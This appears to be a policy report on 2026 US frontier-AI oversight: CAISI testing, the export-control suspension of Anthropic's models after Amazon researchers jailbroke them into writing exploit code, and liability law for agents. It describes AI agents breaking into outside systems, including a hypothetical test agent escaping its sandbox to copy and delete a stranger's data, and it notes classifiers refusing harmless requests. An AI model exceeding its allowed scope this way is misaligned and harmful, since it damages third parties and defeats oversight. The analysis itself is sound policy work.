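Two former officials told AP that the White House recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the president's aides could soften findings to suit the industry. Defenders say that closeness to Trump could bring the testers attention and money. The testers do need more influence. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models before the government took them offline in June, but Transformer reports that the results had little effect on the decision. Yet the arrangement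 would make it harder for the staff to publish a bad result about a company that the president liked. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how the changes in leadership and staffing have affected CAISI's capacity and independence.

### What can testers learn in 30 days?

A short review makes more sense for cyberattacks than for most other dangers. Testers can have a model attack a copy of some software and see whether it breaks in, while a realistic test of biological weapons might take months of laboratory work. They can also prepare the benchmark in advance and start testing before the 30 days begin, because developers may bring in unfinished models. When the model finds a flaw, engineers can often repair it. A longer review would make hospitals and banks wait for a tool that could protect them, and attackers might find the same flaws in the meantime.

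The first opposing argument is that a cyber test misses other risks. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not meet the order's threshold, and nothing in section 3 would prompt a closer look. CAISI's agreements partly fill this gap by covering biological and chemical risks, but they are also voluntary and have no 30-day window for those tests.

Even within cybersecurity, 30 days may be too short to act on the results. If a model found 2,000 serious flaws, software makers would have to fix 67 a day to finish before the review ended. Some makers would need to redesign a product, and a rural hospital might take months to install the fix. The order allows a further period of access for trusted partners but doesn't say how long.

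Researchers also doubt that tests predict how a model will behave outside the laboratory. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from single models to systems of several agents. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, told AP that when an agent books a flight, a tester who checks only the final booking could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

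Even a good test can miss rare failures. If a model completes 1,000 realistic tasks without misbehaving, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (three divided by the number of tasks) at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a model given a million tasks a day by the public would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real use, which Mallen doubts.

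A 30-day test is thus much better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If a model breaks into a hospital's network during the review, officials have a sound reason to want it held back, but under the June order they can only ask the company to wait. A failure to break in shows only that these testers could not make the model do so in the time they had, which is a poor basis for declaring it safe.

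## Export controls used to stop a release: Anthropic's models in June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed an order that explicitly created no mandatory licence for AI models, his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence for two of its models. Lutnick relied on export law, which Congress wrote to control which foreigners can get sensitive American technology. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

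### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look like help with hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the release and approved it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

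Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the administration, and accounts conflict about what happened next. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic said officials never told it why they wanted a pause, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

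Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes his demand that Anthropic apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting either model anywhere in the world or giving it to any "foreign person". He threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

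The letter still allowed Anthropic to serve American citizens and permanent residents, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models worldwide before midnight.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick eased the controls by letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported. On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 was publicly available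 again the next day.

### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS has regularly used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation.

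To use export controls against Anthropic, Commerce needed to show that export law covers AI models, that it had a valid ground for requiring a licence, and that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it.

The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item. A model's weights fit this definition best, because anyone who has a copy can run the model. But Lutnick's letter applied to the models themselves, and he didn't identify any controlled item that they were required for, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a model's answer might itself be technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled hacking tool. This would justify blocking some answers more easily than blocking a whole model.

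Lutnick gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis. But the regulation doesn't obviously justify the letter's wider ban, which also covered people such as a Canadian lawyer or a German student in Ohio.

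The hardest question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Nobody had shipped the models abroad, so Commerce had to read "export" broadly, and for foreigners inside the country it had to rely on the deemed export rule. Under that rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. For example, an American firm that shows a secret chip design to an Indian engineer in San Francisco may need the same licence as if it had sent the design to India.

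Whether the rule applies depends on what counts as a "release". The engineer sees the design and could reproduce it, whereas a Fable user gets answers to questions without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release, and cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to technology alone isn't a release. BIS had also said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export, and all three opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

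The House seems to have shared that view. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The House would have had little reason to pass the bill if BIS already had that power.

The best argument for Commerce is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access resembles a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable version of a program. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation would also better justify cutting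 off a customer who sends millions of questions than one who sends ten.

Commerce's theory is therefore strongest for the weights and the foreign employees who handle them, and weakest for ordinary customers, who made up nearly all the people affected. Rozenshtein notes that even for those employees, a ban could have kept out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

One of those customers, an American company called Legion LegalTech, sued. It had been building Fable 5 into software for lawyers and lost access because it employed developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The company filed its complaint in Washington on June 23 and argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, The Next Web (2026) reported. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never need to decide the question. The company was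 unlikely to win anyway. Cremean (2026) argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions, and the 2018 act exempts most of those decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies.

Anthropic might have had another defence, since the regulations exempt widely distributed software. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the argument about access, because if a customer who uses Fable 5 never receives the software, Anthropic hasn't distributed it.

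### The weights rule of January 2025

The Commerce Department had tried to control AI models once before, by the more conventional route of issuing a rule. In the last days of the Biden administration, its Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau said added a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

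The rule was much narrower than Lutnick's letter. A company would have needed a licence to send a covered model's weights to a data centre abroad, but not to answer a foreign customer's questions from a server in the United States, because the weights would not have left the country. The rule was also public, so every developer could compare its model with the threshold. It exempted open models, whose weights are the easiest to move abroad, but BIS could hardly have controlled a file that anyone can download.

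On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would rescind it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS also promised a replacement. Officials said the rule would have "stifled American innovation". The regulation formally removing it took effect 18 months later, on November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). So in June 2026 the regulations still contained a public control on model weights, which the administration was declining to enforce while it enforced a broader, private control against one company.

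The November regulation also restricted remote access to advanced chips, although Congress still hadn't passed the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. If courts accept the chip regulation, Commerce will find it easier to claim power over remote use of models. But the chip rule relies on hardware having been physically exported, while Anthropic's weights can stay in the United States.

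### What the government said in its defence

Sacks described the letter as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. He said the Amazon technique allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the alarm with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but he said the letter rested on an evaluation of the model's risks and not "on a phone call".

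Kessler also said that BIS had not needed other departments' agreement. Officials from State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but BIS doesn't necessarily consult them before it sends an is-informed letter. That may be a good answer on the military intelligence ground, but it doesn't address the emerging technology ground. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members had asked whether Commerce followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the 2018 act requires before officials identify a technology as emerging. They wanted to know how Fable and Mythos had come to be among the things an is-informed letter could cover, which Kessler's answer about approval doesn't explain.

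When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. That answer seems to conflict with Transformer's report that CAISI's tests had little effect on the decision, and the department has published no assessment that would resolve the conflict.

Anthropic published its own account, which said that all eight of the other models it tested could reproduce the single exploit in Amazon's report. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but at least one outside security researcher who saw Amazon's findings agreed that they were unremarkable. According to the R Street Institute, she said Amazon's researchers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

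Whether Anthropic's comparison answers the government depends on what export controls are for. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two approaches. Under the first, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do more than existing tools allow, and Anthropic's comparison is nearly a complete defence. Under the second, they act whenever a model has a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second, stricter approach, since nobody can take back a capability after it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late.

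That argument is much stronger for published weights than for Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off in an evening. It still applies to some extent, since an attacker would keep any exploit the model had already written. But if eight other models could write the same exploit, switching off Fable 5 did little to keep it from anyone.

Semafor reported that officials were also concerned about a Mythos partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern would fit the rule on foreign military intelligence far better than the Amazon report does. Hoefer cautions that the account came from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody in the government raised the issue with it.

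### How Anthropic got its models back

CAISI's staff had a larger part in lifting the controls. They joined talks with Anthropic on June 15, along with the National Cyber Director's office, while Lutnick called in from a summit in France. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also caused more false alarms, so Fable 5 would refuse ordinary debugging requests more often. CAISI tested and approved the new safeguards before Commerce lifted the controls, according to the Miami Herald.

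Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI has not published its findings. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because Lutnick shut down the model while it was running with the old safeguards.

Anthropic also made broader promises to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside federal testers, and provide computing power for government research. It presented these as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. It may well have wanted to do some of this anyway, but it was negotiating weeks after filing for a stock market listing, while Lutnick was keeping two of its products off the market.

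### Critics on both sides

Two House Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two House Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. Most of their twelve questions were about evidence and fairness. They asked whether Commerce had judged other models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what the company would have to do to get the controls lifted.

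At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy in private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Unlike most critics, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, worried that the government might have too little power. He said Anthropic had cooperated, but asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward.

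The R Street Institute, which had supported the administration's light-touch policy, doubted that the order could work. Users can disguise their location with cheap software, and an American could forward Fable's answers to a friend abroad. R Street also argued that foreign governments would now see dependence on American AI as a liability. Semafor found some early signs of this among European officials, who were frustrated that decisions in Washington determined what they could use.

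Security specialists objected because they had lost a tool for finding flaws. More than 120 professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and adopt a new process for assessing risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Earlier in June, before the directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He had also asked for safeguards against political favouritism.

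He had reason to worry about favouritism. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, according to Gulf Times' *Anthropic has strong case against Pentagon blacklisting*. The Pentagon had never given an American company that label. Anthropic challenged the designation in court and was still fighting it when Lutnick's letter arrived. Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right to throw the company out.

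None of this shows that Lutnick acted out of spite, and he lifted the controls in less than three weeks, after technical talks, which makes that motive less likely. But Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Without published criteria, Commerce could not show outsiders that it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

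### Did it amount to licensing?

Under export controls, Anthropic needed the government's permission for 18 days to give its models to most of the world. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials acted after the release and without any agreed threshold.

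The answer is less clear for the rest of the industry. Under a licensing law, the company that plans to release a model in December would know which office to apply to, what to submit and when to expect an answer. Under the policy of June 2026, it had no duty to apply for anything, but it could get a letter three days after the release. That gives officials a discretionary veto, which can be harder on a company than a licence because nobody can meet its conditions in advance.

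The veto can also influence companies that never receive a letter. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's partial reprieve, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a few partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. Kessler told Bera that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary route in the June 2 order.

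Even so, this power has a gap that a real licence would not, because export law restricts only foreigners' access. Anthropic had to cut off Americans only because it couldn't tell them apart from other users. A rival that checked its customers' passports could have kept serving Americans. The more reliably companies verify identity, the less control this kind of letter gives the government over a domestic release.

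### What a statute would add

Lutnick's critics disagree about how much power the government should have, but they point to similar procedural gaps. The table compares what happened in June with what Congress could require.

| Question | June 2026 | Under a statute |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model too dangerous? | Commerce published no standard | A published test that applies to every developer |
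| What evidence must officials give? | Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence | A written technical assessment, with any secret parts kept separate |
| Can the company fix the problem first? | The two sides disagree about whether it had a fair chance | A fixed period, unless the danger is immediate |
| Who decides? | The commerce secretary, without required approval from other departments | A named official, after review by qualified testers |
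| How does the order end? | It ran "until further notice" and ended after negotiations | A deadline for judging new safeguards |
| Who can review the decision? | A court, in a field where judges usually defer | A court or independent panel, with a quick hearing |

The main drawback of such a process is delay. If criminals were using a jailbreak to shut down power stations, officials couldn't spend a month exchanging memos with the developer. Congress could allow an immediate order that expires unless officials justify it within, say, ten days. The FRONTIER Act also includes emergency orders. A ten-day limit would have forced Commerce to defend its evidence by June 22, four days before it gave Anthropic any relief.

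A statute would also need a way to decide which jailbreaks matter, because no developer can prevent all of them. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. The scale is a sensible start, but someone other than the companies drafting it would have to do the scoring, because they sell the models it would apply to.

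Commerce could clarify its controls without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use a temporary category on its control list to publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer could see what is controlled. But a published list would not settle whether someone who queries a model on an American server has received an export, and the government's power over ordinary customers' access depends on the answer. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, doubts that a system built to control things can effectively govern capabilities. If Congress wants the government to be able to stop a release, it can avoid the problem by writing a law that covers releases directly.

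## Existing law and company self-policing: the administration's position since September 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems, and calls for a federal law on frontier models were growing. President Trump answered that the country already had enough law. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes his post promising to look for "BAD" in the industry using "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had also said early that month that there were more than enough laws to govern AI, according to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*.

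Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made the argument in more detail. He is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in Trump's first term and later led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). On September 30 he told CNBC that consumer-protection and product-liability law, the Justice Department and other agencies could already deal with the harms AI causes. According to Asianet Newsable, he also rejected a pause in development and said the government would promote AI and safety together, as it had with aviation and as the SEC does with investment.

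Those comparisons don't help his case much, because the government promoted growth and safety in both aviation and securities with new, specialised law. In 1926 Congress passed a statute that required federal licences for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft. It created the SEC in 1934 because ordinary fraud law had done too little to protect investors before the crash of 1929.

Clayton's tone changed in October, after Trump put him in charge of a new task force on AI. On October 17 he said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". About AI products that hack into websites, he said, "If your product does that, you are responsible." MeriTalk (2026) reports that his task force was also considering mandatory incident reporting. A general duty to report would go beyond the laws he had called adequate two weeks earlier.

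Democrats have also made the first half of this argument. In April 2023 the FTC, the Justice Department's civil rights division and two other agencies said in a joint statement that their existing powers covered automated systems. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said there was no AI exemption to the laws on the books. But the Biden administration wanted more than those laws. It made developers report on their largest models and said it would work with Congress on legislation.

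### An agent in a stranger's server

Most of the harms officials have in mind when they cite existing law involve criminals misusing models. The laws work well in those cases, since breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whatever tools are used. The 2026 incidents raised a harder problem because in many of them nobody had told the agent to attack the victim.

Suppose a developer wants to test how well its new agent can hack. Its engineers build a practice network, tell the agent to find a certain file there, and leave it running overnight. They think the network is sealed off, but a wrong setting has left it connected to the internet. When the agent can't find the file, it tries other computers and gets into a server belonging to an Ohio dental supplier that nobody at the developer has heard of. It copies 3,000 customer records and deletes some files. The supplier pays investigators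 $40,000 and loses $60,000 in sales.

| Law | What someone must prove | Who brings the case | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without permission | The Justice Department, or the supplier if its losses reach $5,000 | No employee meant to enter the server |
| FTC Act, unfair practices | Substantial injury that the victims couldn't avoid and the benefits don't outweigh | The FTC | One accident may not be enough |
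| FTC Act, deceptive practices | A misleading claim that matters to customers | The FTC | The company may have claimed nothing |
| Strict product liability | A defect in a product the company sold | The supplier | The agent was not yet on sale |
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the loss | The supplier | Courts may refuse to compensate purely financial losses |

### Computer fraud and intent

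Section 4 of Trump's June order directs the attorney general to prioritise using three criminal statutes against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". These are sections 1028 (identity fraud), 1030 (computer fraud) and 1343 (wire fraud) of the criminal code. The order couldn't create a new crime, so prosecutors still have to prove every element of an offence as Congress defined it.

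Section 1030 is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its broadest offence covers a person who intentionally gets into a computer without permission and obtains information from it. The law applies to nearly any machine on the internet. In the example the agent had no permission and took 3,000 records, so the difficulty is intent. Prosecutors can't charge a program, and they can usually charge a company only for what its employees or other human agents did in the course of their work. These engineers meant to attack a computer they owned.

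A prosecutor might argue that the engineers intended the agent to break into whatever it came across. That would be plausible if they had told it to find the file anywhere, by any means, but much less so if they had named the practice network. Proving recklessness alone wouldn't be enough, because the act punishes people who recklessly damage a computer only if they first got into it intentionally.

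The case becomes much stronger once a human knows what is happening. If an engineer sees that the agent is in an unfamiliar server and lets it continue out of curiosity, a jury could find that she intended the rest of the intrusion. Unfortunately, this means that a company that watches its agents closely will collect evidence of what its staff knew, which it could have avoided by leaving the agents unattended overnight. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed that the fact was probably true and took active steps to avoid confirming it. Leaving an agent unwatched is careless, but it probably doesn't meet that test.

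The other two statutes have the same limitation. Wire fraud requires a scheme to cheat someone out of money or property. The identity statute punishes people who knowingly misuse identity documents or personal identifiers. If the agent had used a stolen identity to get into the server, prosecutors would still have to show that a person knew about it.

The supplier could sue under the computer-fraud act, since its $40,000 investigation alone is well above the $5,000 minimum. But it would have to prove a violation, which requires the same intent. The act also bars civil claims for negligent software design, and the developer would certainly cite that bar in its defense.

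### Unfair and deceptive practices

The FTC has an easier task than a prosecutor because it doesn't have to prove intent. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

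A deception claim depends on what the developer has told the public. If the developer said on its website that it tested agents only in sealed environments, and its staff knew that earlier tests had leaked, the FTC would have a good case. If the developer had said nothing about its tests, the FTC would have to argue that the developer's silence misled customers, which is harder.

Unfairness fits the accident better, because the supplier could hardly have protected itself from a test it didn't know about. The FTC has also used its unfairness power for years against companies with careless data security, and a federal appeals court upheld that use in 2015 in a case against the Wyndham hotel group. But Wyndham had lost its own customers' data, while the people in the supplier's records had no dealings with the AI developer. The developer would also argue that hacking tests protect the public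 by finding dangerous abilities before release. A court might accept that argument after one honest mistake, but it would have less reason to accept it after the fourth.

An FTC win would do little for the supplier. For a first breach of the general ban, the FTC normally gets an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and it can seek fines if the company later breaks the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main shortcut for recovering victims' money. An order wouldn't pay for the investigators, but it could still be valuable because it might require the developer to check every test network for 20 years.

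### Product liability and negligence

Product liability is mostly state law. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that the maker sold a defective product and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The supplier would struggle to show a sale, because the developer was still testing the agent and hadn't sold it to anyone. Strict liability would fit better if a customer's agent did the same thing a month after release.

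Courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product under liability law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, which runs a chatbot app, after a teenager's suicide, but that was an early ruling in one case. Many states also expect the plaintiff to describe a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used, and even developers don't know how to build a capable agent that never exceeds its instructions.

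Negligence is the supplier's best claim. Its lawyers could argue, without having to explain how the model works, that a careful company checks whether a network is connected to the internet before running a hacking agent on it, and a jury would understand that. The main obstacle is that many states bar negligence damages for purely financial loss, where nobody was injured and no property was damaged. The deleted files might count as property, but the $60,000 in lost sales would be harder to recover.

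The supplier also has to find out whom to sue. It knows that someone entered its server but may have no way to tell that the intruder was a test agent in California. Unless the developer discloses what happened, these laws may never be used. The administration's case for existing law therefore depends on incident reporting more than Clayton acknowledged in September.

It also depends on the states. Clayton and Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, both cite product liability, yet the White House's March 2026 framework would stop states from penalising a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct. The example involves no third party, because the developer ran the agent itself. If a customer had run the agent, the developer would claim the framework's protection, even though Clayton holds developers responsible for what their products do.

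### Two drafts on who pays

On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as a way to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue. According to the National Law Review, a developer would be liable in federal court when its AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person did it. State laws would stay in force.

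This addresses almost exactly the gap in the example. The supplier would no longer have to prove what the engineers were thinking. The test would be whether a person who did what the agent did would have broken the law, and a person who forced his way into the server and copied its records clearly would have broken it.

Intent would still matter, because breaking into a computer is a crime only if the person means to do it. A court would have to decide what it means for an agent to intend something. Judges could look at the agent's record of its steps. If the agent had noted that the server was outside the test but might hold the file, the intrusion would look deliberate. If it had mistaken the supplier's address for one on the practice network, a person who made the same mistake might not have committed a crime, and the supplier would again have to prove negligence. The final statute should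 say which evidence of intent counts.

Senator Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would instead create federal claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, covering financial and psychological harm as well as injury. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) notes that plaintiffs wouldn't have to show a safer design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". Customers who substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it would be liable as developers.

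Blackburn's version would make clear that financial losses count, which matters a great deal to the supplier. Trahan's is simpler for a victim who can see what an agent did but can't say what was wrong with its design. Both would expose developers to more lawsuits than the White House wants. According to the National Law Review, it is unclear whether Trump would sign a bill like Trahan's.

### What the companies signed

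Clayton relied on existing laws, while Trump asked the companies to police themselves. On September 29 he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft, which had agreed to let CAISI test its models, was not among the signatories.

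The signatories agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of them. First, each company will set up robust internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The main concerns are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

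Second, an internal team will check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent board committee will oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and outside auditors, and make sure the company deals with what they find.

The developer in the example would have broken the first promise, at least on a literal reading. But no company can honestly promise that its models will never do something unintended, so the clause makes more sense as a promise to try hard. The second and third layers could have prevented the accident, because an internal team, or an auditor who inspected the test network, might have noticed the open connection before the agent found it.

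An audit of controls also checks only whether a company's safeguards work as the company intended, not whether they are good enough. If the developer had decided to check its test networks once a year, the auditor could confirm that it did so and give it a clean report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, but did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. None of the four layers requires a company to show the auditor's findings to the government or the public.

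The board committee is the most useful addition to the 2023 commitments. An engineer who is worried about a test can lose an argument with a manager who wants to ship the product, and a committee that hears directly from auditors gives that concern another way to reach the board. It is less clear what independence means at a company whose founder controls the votes for its board, and the one-page text does not define the term.

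The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories accepted that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets this as postponing legislation. The firm also warns that regular meetings between rivals to set standards could create antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of development. Existing law may therefore make self-policing riskier for the companies, giving them one practical reason to want a statute.

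### Can the FTC enforce a promise?

A public promise can become enforceable if a company breaks it and customers have relied on it. The FTC has brought many deception cases against companies that ignored their own privacy policies. The closest precedent for the accord is Safe Harbor, an arrangement between the United States and the European Union that let American companies volunteer to follow certain rules on personal data. The FTC pursued companies that falsely claimed to be members.

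Most of those companies had let their certification lapse, which was easy to check. Few of the accord's promises are as easy to check. The FTC would find it hard to prove, for example, that a company's controls were not "robust". The clearest commitment is to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, which signatories reportedly agreed to do. If a company without an auditor advertised in January that it was complying with the accord, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. If the company missed the deadline but made no new claims about compliance, the FTC would have to show that customers still believed the September promise and cared about it.

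Deception law also gives companies a reason to say less. If a developer publishes a detailed account of its test procedures, the FTC can check the developer's conduct against it, but it is harder to show that a vague account is deceptive. Lawyers do take the risk seriously, and the National Law Review advises AI companies to make sure that their public statements about safety match their internal records.

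The agency would also have to choose to bring the case. Its chairman, Ferguson, attended the signing and thinks the country has enough AI law. He may see enforcement as a way to show that existing law is enough, or he may be reluctant to embarrass companies that the president has just praised. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws even if he doesn't.

### The Super Intelligence Force

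Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs are Ferguson, Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Congress did not create it, and it has no power of its own to fine a company or block a release.

The Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on October 15. The charter gives it 120 days, though Wiles may extend its work or transfer its functions to another agency, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, which relays POLITICO's account. If the 120 days run from October 15, they end on February 12, 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress.

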